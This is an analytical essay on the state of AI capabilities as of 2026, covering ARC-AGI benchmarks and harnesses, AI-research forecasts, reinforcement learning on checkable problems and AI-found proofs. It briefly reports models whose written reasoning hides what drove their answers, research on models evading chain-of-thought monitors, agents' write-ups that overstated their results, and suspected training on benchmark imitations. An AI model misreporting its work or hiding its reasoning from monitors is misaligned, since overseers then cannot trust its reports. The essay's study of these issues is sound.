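Some predictions about AI's limits were specific enough to test, such as ARC Prize's forecast about how many moves machines would need, which Astra refuted within months. Marcus named a mechanism but no date in his "miracle" remark about cognitive models, and LeCun gave neither a date nor a test when he dismissed human-level language models. Chollet has made one claim that anyone can check. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI can't yet perform a single job from 2022 from end to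 end, "not even translator or customer support associate". An AI that did one such job without supervision would refute the claim.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have been more willing to give numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with measurable predictions for each year from 2025 to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the measurable predictions had been slower than forecast, at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

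Chollet released the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system infers a new rule from a few examples. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score on the private puzzles reached 53.5%, thanks to test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights while it works on a new puzzle. Models that reason at length before answering came next, and Astra now scores 98.5%. But as of March 2026, language models without such reasoning still did badly.

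The result therefore refutes the claim that deep learning won't do it, but not the narrower claim that pretraining alone won't. Developers got past the limit by adding something, which is good evidence that someone will find the next addition, but weak evidence about when, and no evidence that today's systems already contain it. A high score may also come from a substitute for the component, such as training on imitations of the puzzles, which ARC Prize suspects happened here. Once systems pass a test, critics can't cite it to show that the component is missing, but passing isn't enough to show that the component is present.

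The list of limits overcome so far is also selective, because it leaves out those that remain, such as robots' inability to clear a dinner table. A fair count would take every limit the critics named at some past date and calculate the share overcome since. That share might be large, but it would not be 100%.

### Whose intelligence is in the harness?

Chollet's foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves, to support his objection that harnesses contain human intelligence. Nobody would credit the model with that score. The foundation objects equally to harnesses with general strategies for ARC-style games, and even to those whose designers chose tools to suit such games. The people it tests get no briefing and no tools.

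Defenders reply that a general-purpose harness contains no such strategy. OpenAI says the harness behind Astra's 99.9% changes two settings to match real-world use and does not specifically target the games. TNW adds that any developer can call the same features. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's case, because a person remembers the thinking behind the last move, while ARC Prize's basic harness discards the model's reasoning unless the model writes it down.

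Chollet's formula for priors suggests a way to judge between them. Applied to a harness, it gives the share of the solution that the harness brings with it:

1 − H(S | harness) ÷ H(S)

This is 1 for the replayed moves, since nothing remains to be worked out, and close to 0 for an empty notes file. Most harnesses fall in between, so it is better to treat "task-specific" and "general-purpose" as ends of a scale.

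Two harnesses for the public ARC-AGI-3 games differ in how much method they prescribe. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, instruct the model to write the game's rules as a program, test it against what happens, and plan inside it. The developer Jeremy Berman prescribed no method. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he gave Anthropic's Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. Opus 5 scored 96.2% and wrote 269 programs along the way, including code to interpret the screen for all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for 9.

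GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on these 25 games without either harness, 73.7% with Berman's and 95.4% with the one from Zeng and colleagues. About 60 points came with general-purpose programming tools, and about 22 more with a method that people had worked out. This split is approximate because Zeng and colleagues took the games that went badly, reran them at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Opus 5 needed the method much less because it came up with a good deal of it unprompted.

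None of these scores is official. The public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize refuses to treat scores on the public games as a measure of progress because developers can prepare for them.

A result should therefore count for the model to the extent that the harness would work unchanged on a task its designer did not anticipate. The obvious check is to try it on such a task and see whether the gain survives. Even if it does, the model may have learned the same strategies by training on imitations of the benchmark's games. ARC Prize's rules also forbid such training, but it is much harder to detect. The foundation originally meant to keep harnesses out of its official scores. It now publishes results from its own harness and the developer's side by side, which seems the right compromise.

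### Rapid progress on some tasks and slow progress on others

A third group accepts most of what developers say about AI's capabilities but disputes what follows from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of the transformation, that institutions need serious reform, and that society should work harder to withstand AI's harms, in addition to aligning the models. They disagree both with those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with those who want technology made to fit existing institutions. Their important claim for the dispute over missing components is that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and its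 performance on open-ended ones.

Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. They spent less than half the money. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced similar results.

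Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. The evidence also doesn't show that the gap is "growing". That would take at least two measurements, and the group has published only one for open-ended research. It plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

It is also unclear whether a model's success at a task depends on how checkable the result is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Success was measurable, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The inference code that OpenAI's agents mostly fail at is presumably checkable too. The more important distinction may be between improving something that exists and thinking of something new.

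The AI Futures Project reads the evidence very differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 is about 1.74). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

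Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead deserve credit for saying how badly the news surprised them. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecasts had barely moved. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but several rest on the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at about 1.2. The method that gives February 2027 also typically assumes that AI's research taste, its sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, had already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell far short of that. Anthropic's internal models may be much better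 than the one they used, but outsiders can't check.

The two groups also disagree about what happens once AI does most of the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeals to Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the total speed-up is only about 2, rising to about 9 if it does 90% of the work at that speed. The present estimate of 1.7 would require AI to take over at least 41% of the work, which is consistent with people remaining the bottleneck but also with their soon ceasing to be. A speed-up of 10 would be much harder to reconcile with people remaining the bottleneck, because AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. The formula assumes that the slow part can't shrink, but a company might shrink it by steering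 its research towards problems that machines can check.

Narayanan concedes that the agents' weaknesses in research might be overcome soon. He still predicts no sudden break, even when AI can do every task in most office jobs, because people will do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. That is plausible, but it makes his position hard to refute, because any work AI takes over can then be counted as specifiable. He does say in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that his framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself.

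### Where the camps would expect different results

Few of these people have said what result would change their minds, so some of the expectations below are inferences from their positions.

- Unfamiliar games unlike any that developers could have imitated in training. Developers should expect Astra's efficiency to carry over. If scores fall sharply, Chollet's suspicion of preparation was right.
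- A harness moved unchanged from games to, say, laboratory work. If it is truly general, most of the gain should survive. If its designers supplied the strategy, little will.
- New attempts at unpublished research questions. The AI Futures Project's dates require papers that expert reviewers would accept, probably within a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect improvement on checkable tasks to continue without bringing this about.
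- The pace of AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI's contribution to climb well past 1.7. If stubborn bottlenecks remain, it should level off even as agents get better at their tasks.
- A whole job from 2022, done without supervision. Anyone who thinks the AGI era has begun should expect an example soon. Narayanan expects the tasks to go to AI while a person still holds the job together.
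- The ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage. Marcus expects systems to go on having trouble wherever the goal is open-ended, whatever they score on games.
- Clearing a dinner table in an unfamiliar kitchen, without training for it. LeCun expects systems built on language models to fail at this however good their harness is. If general learning works as Brockman believes, enough of the right training should be sufficient.

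## Whether training on checkable problems has supplied reasoning

Developers have their strongest case on reasoning, because they can point both to a training method meant to improve it and to proofs that nobody had found before. The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 made famous in 2024 and 2025. All three models have since been superseded, but R1 is the easiest to explain because DeepSeek published how it was trained.

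### One round of training

DeepSeek's version first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024). One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem, such as how many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly by chance.
2. A program checks each final answer against the correct one, 114, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With code it would run tests instead.
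3. The program scores each attempt against the group, as (reward − mean reward) ÷ spread, where the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, in proportion to the score. A limit on the size of each change keeps a few lucky attempts from upsetting the model.

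If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and a wrong one scores about −0.58.

If only one attempt in eight were correct, it would score +2.65, so rare successes change the model more. But if all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will get at least one success in a group of eight only about 8% of the time, so it learns slowly from very hard problems. Because it learns nothing from problems it never solves, some people suspect that such training can't teach a model anything really new.

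The program also checks only the answer. A lucky guess after bad working gets the same reward as a sound argument.

### Why the working gets longer

As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the model's working typically grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, even though DeepSeek didn't reward it for writing more. The model also started going back over its steps and trying other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

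The usual explanation is that a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A problem that needs more computation has to be spread over many tokens, with intermediate results written down for later tokens to use. Attempts that include checking a sum reach the right answer more often, so training makes checking more common.

But length is a poor measure of reasoning, because some of the growth in length was an unintended effect of the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek divided the penalty for a wrong attempt by its length, so each token of a long wrong answer was penalized less.

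Extra thinking time improves accuracy. With the basic harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC Prize's games when testers turned its reasoning off. Extra time can also be used for separate attempts at the same problem. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took its most common answer from 64 attempts. Both uses of extra time have limits, and in Apple's 2025 puzzle study the models tested failed completely once the puzzles got long enough.

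### The results of 2026

The research group Epoch AI had mathematicians write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. When it was released in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, so it is not a clean test of OpenAI's models.

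Solving open problems is better evidence of reasoning, since no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the run of successes on such problems from May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute makes this result weaker evidence of what the model did alone.

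Then on October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow put the total at 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, though others count differently. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

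#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

This hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The task is to decide whether each variable can be made true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is satisfied. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with n.

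On October 26 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Leaving out a less important factor, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the number of steps as

2^O(n · log log n ÷ √log n)

As n grows, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, but only when n is very large. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the multiplier of n is still about 0.66 when n is 2^100. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

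So the algorithm has no practical use. Finding it was still a striking piece of reasoning, because researchers had based many other results on the hypothesis being true, and the model could not have found the algorithm by repeating what its training texts assumed.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

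#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Proving it would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread. In August an Anthropic employee challenged Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros beyond a certain distance from the line. Human experts have worked out how that proof works, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

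On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not a subtly different one, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Mathematicians have also proved that two of those checkers cannot accept an invalid proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

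Alpöge gave Claude a great deal of direction. He worked with it for months, combined two ideas from a simpler setting and chose where to apply them. Near the end, Claude worked in areas of number theory that he says he has not mastered. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone.

| Result (2026) | What people did | What the model did |
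|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Set the challenge | Improved the bound, drawing on decades of published research |
| OpenAI's October release | Chose the problems and, for most results, wrote a single prompt | Solved under 10% of the problems it received |
| Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Helped with the presentation | Found the core algorithm |
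| Riemann hypothesis, November | Guided the work for months and chose the line of attack | Supplied much of the technical argument |

Just before Thanksgiving, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw this question, open since 1979, as a step toward P versus NP, the more famous and still open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

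#### Are these just the problems that suit AI?

The low success rate in the October release makes this a reasonable worry. If OpenAI tried thousands of problems, its model may have solved only those that happened to be easy for it. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to explain this way. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), notes that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams reports that superforecasters had also thought a proof unlikely to come soon, giving a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

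In 2022, Fortnow thought it was a distant dream that an AI system could fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

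If reasoning means drawing conclusions by steps that support them, a checked proof is a very clear example of it. A blind search could in principle also produce a valid proof, but 14 million tokens is far too few for a blind search to find an algorithm that complexity theorists had been unable to find since 1999.

### Did training only sharpen what was already there?

Perhaps the pretrained model could already solve these problems and reinforcement learning only made it do so more reliably. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

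pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt may therefore still be able to produce the answer when given many.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually solved more problems when both had many attempts, sometimes 256 or more.

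For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. It solves about one problem on the first attempt and about 92 within 256 attempts. Now suppose training makes it always solve 60 of the problems and never solve the other 40. It then solves 60 whether it gets one attempt or 256. The trained model is far more useful, but within 256 attempts it solves fewer problems than the base model did.

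One good reply is that some of the base models' successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the working by hand and found sound solutions to hard problems, so luck can't explain all of the successes. But when Wen and colleagues had another model check the working as well as the answer, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025).

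The second reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but practising on easier puzzles can teach it methods that lead to its first success on a harder one. It can then learn from the harder puzzle too, because the scores are no longer all zero.

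The Nvidia result doesn't show that training usually lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did no better, or did worse, when both were given many attempts. The starting model had also learned from R1's written solutions, so it wasn't a pure base model.

The objection that a base model "could already do this" can never be wrong unless the number of attempts is limited. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a proof is 10,000 tokens long and a base model has a 99% chance of getting each token right. Its chance of producing the whole proof is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. The real chance would be higher because there are many ways to write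 a proof, but if training raised it to one in ten, "sharpening" would be a poor description of the change.

The new proofs show that the finished systems can go beyond what anyone knew, which makes it much less important whether the ability was latent. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because pretraining, model size and thinking time may also have helped. An obvious test would be to give the base version of Anthropic's internal model the same 14 million tokens and see whether it finds the 3-SAT algorithm. Outsiders can't run this test, and Anthropic hasn't reported running it.

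### Is the written working the real reasoning?

Some critics doubt that the text a model writes before its answer has much to do with how it gets the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to questions and, in cases where the hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the text before the answer mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%.

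*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while the model was still writing. On easy questions that mostly needed recall, the programs could often predict the answer well before the written reasoning reached it, so the model didn't need much of that text to find the answer. On harder questions that took several steps, the answer formed gradually as the model wrote.

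These results are consistent if the role of a model's written reasoning depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. When a question is easy, or a hint gives the answer away, the model doesn't need the text, which may be a rationalisation. When a problem is too long to solve without writing anything down, the text is part of the computation. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) drew this distinction and found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task required them to reason in writing.

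An accurate account of how a model reached its answer matters much less for judging whether it can reason than for safety, where people read the working to find out what the model is doing. A mathematician can misremember how she found a proof without making the proof any less valid. Lean likewise checks the steps of the final argument without relying on any account of where they came from. An accurate account also matters when a model gives advice that no program can check, because the written reasons may then be the only grounds for trusting the conclusion.

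### Reasoning about messy evidence

In AI research the evidence comes from experiments, and there models have done much worse.

In Owen and Bye's study for Epoch AI, published on October 7, models had to invent a training method that matched the gain from a human-designed method they were not shown. For instance, if ordinary training scored 50 and the human method 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but unlike the first two, they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent new methods.

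In a July test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. They designed it to avoid benchmarks, because these leave out open-ended research, and blind peer review, which they consider overstretched and erratic.

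The details of these failures suggest that the models reasoned poorly, not just that they lacked research taste. Epoch AI found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. The agents in the other study gave up promising directions after trying them on small or artificial data. In both cases the models drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support.

One likely reason a model can refute a famous hypothesis yet make such mistakes is that proofs give it quicker and clearer feedback than training experiments do. A model working on a proof can try an idea by writing it down, and each step is either valid or not. A training experiment takes time and money, and produces a noisy number that the model has to interpret. Models may have had far less practice at interpreting such results. The lack of a check can't fully explain the mistakes, because Epoch AI's task had a measurable result.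 The need for a new idea can't either, because the 3-SAT algorithm was new.

This is a guess, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an unreleased model found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, while the studies of AI research used publicly available models. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's result favours Williams for now, but it covers only one task, and the other study covers only two research questions, which is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

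### Where reasoning stands

As of December 2026, reasoning counts as supplied for problems where a program can check the answer exactly and with little computation. The proofs meet Marcus's demand for correct answers well outside the training examples, and nobody could have put them in the training data. The evidence about which part of the system's training or operation produces the reasoning is weaker. Removing the written working lowers scores on hard tasks, and experiments on small models show that reinforcement learning can extend what they solve, but nobody has published the same comparison for the systems that produced the proofs. If a base model found the 3-SAT algorithm with the same number of tokens, pretraining would deserve most of the credit now given to reinforcement learning, though the system's reasoning would be just as good.

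Marcus also asked for reliability in open-ended real tasks, which training on checkable problems hasn't yet been shown to supply. A larger shadow evaluation could change that, but it would need perhaps twenty unpublished questions, a current model, and graders who don't know which papers a machine wrote. If the graders accepted the agents' papers about as often as human ones and found their conclusions no more overstated, it would be hard to name a kind of reasoning needed for research that the agents still lacked.

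## Whether models now learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently

A model can reason well about mathematics, which it has practised extensively, and still be slow to learn something new. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task, and the latest version consists of video games without instructions. The best AI model scored 0.5% on it in March 2026, and in November one scored 100%. Whether this shows that models now learn new tasks quickly depends on how the test is scored and how unfamiliar the games were to the models.

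### Two versions made of puzzles, one made of games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new input. Models usually receive the colours as digits. Here is a tiny puzzle in the same format, invented for illustration:

```
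First example      Second example     Test
in       out       in       out       in       answer
0 3 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 3    0 0 0
0 0 0    0 0 0     3 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 3
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    3 0 0     0 0 5    0 0 5
5 5 5    5 5 5     5 5 5    5 5 5     5 5 5    5 5 5
```

The 3 drops two rows in the first example but only one in the second, so the rule can't be "move down two rows". "Move to the third row" and "fall until something is in the way" both fit the examples, but they give different answers in the test, where a 5 already occupies the third row. Most people would have the 3 land on top of the 5. The examples don't prove that answer right. People choose it because they assume the digits stand for solid objects, which is the kind of basic knowledge Chollet thinks people are born with.

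Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder. A rule may have several steps or use symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They contain no explanation of what winning involves. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both with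 half the code of two separate programs.

One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, though a new player knows none of this. A sensible player would press a key and see which shape moves, since that shape is probably the player's own. A few more presses would show which cells are walls. Touching a guard would show what guards do, though the player may then have to restart the level. The patrols are harder, because the player has to predict where they will be when a move ends. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Thirteen people tried tu93 in ARC Prize's tests, and nine finished all nine levels.

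### How the score works

For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves that people needed, h, by the number the AI needed, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

If people needed 10 moves to finish a level and the AI needed 20, it scores 25%. If it needed 50, it scores 4%, the lowest possible score for a finished level, because official tests stop a model at five times as many moves as people needed. Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves keeps a system from earning much credit by trying everything. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

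A player that finishes a level in fewer moves than people do can earn extra credit. The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The difference hardly matters, because extra credit can only make up for slow play on other levels, not for levels the player never finished.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. Suppose people need 10 moves on every level, and a model takes 10 moves on each of the first three levels, takes 20 on the fourth and never finishes the others. Its score for the game is

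(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21 = 33%

A model that matched people on the easy first level and then got stuck would score 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. So a low score may mean that a model plays slowly, or that it plays one level well and then fails. The overall score is the average across games.

### What 100% means for people

The human figures come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486. At first the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed this to the median player, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best possible score out of reach. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% at the same time. The two changes together raised both human and AI scores by about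 half a percentage point, so they don't explain the rise in AI scores since.

The median player here means the median among those who finished the level, so a model that scores 100% is doing better than the typical person tested. By ARC Prize's table, people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed 145, or 42%. Only 2 of 12 people completed the game sp80. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two people solved each one. Few individuals could have solved them all, and the private games are harder.

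But the testers had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so trying something is often quicker for a person than thinking it through. Some of a model's advantage in moves may come from thinking longer before each move rather than from learning faster.

### From under 1% to 100%

The dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are the highest for each model. From September, the top scores come from tests in which the model kept its state between moves using its developer's own method. With ARC Prize's basic harness, a model keeps only what it writes down. The table shows scores from the two setups separately, and all are on private games. The basic-harness scores from October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

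| 2026 | Model | Basic harness | Developer's own way of keeping state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score is about what a model would get for finishing the first level of every six-level game at human speed, plus the second level in about a third of them. OpenAI thought the harness was partly responsible for the score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims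 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings like this as fair, as long as they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them.

With OpenAI's own method of keeping state, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels and, according to ARC Prize, an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level. This is a large margin, even allowing for the extra moves made by testers who pressed keys freely.

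Smaller models are still very bad at the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games. The two models may not have played under the same conditions, but such a wide gap between their game scores suggests that skill at the puzzles carries over only weakly to the games.

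### Learning during the test itself

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest for outside teams. Entrants have no internet access during the evaluation, so they can't use GPT or Claude, and they must publish their code to win a prize. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. A year earlier, the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to the foundation's contest report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Another 2026 system, trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

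Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Entries to these contests have mostly relied on test-time training, program search, or both.

#### Test-time training

In test-time training, a system changes a model's weights while working on a single puzzle. The puzzle with the falling 3 has only two examples, far too few to train on, so the system makes more from them. It can turn every grid in the puzzle on its side, so that the 3 falls to the left, or replace every 3 with an 8. The puzzle still has a consistent rule as long as every grid gets the same change. Counting mirror images, a grid has eight orientations. With ten ways of swapping the colours as well, two examples become 160. The system trains the model to predict the outputs of these examples from their inputs, then has it predict the answer to the test.

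*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that works in this way. To save time it uses a method known as LoRA, which leaves each large table of weights, W, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W + BA

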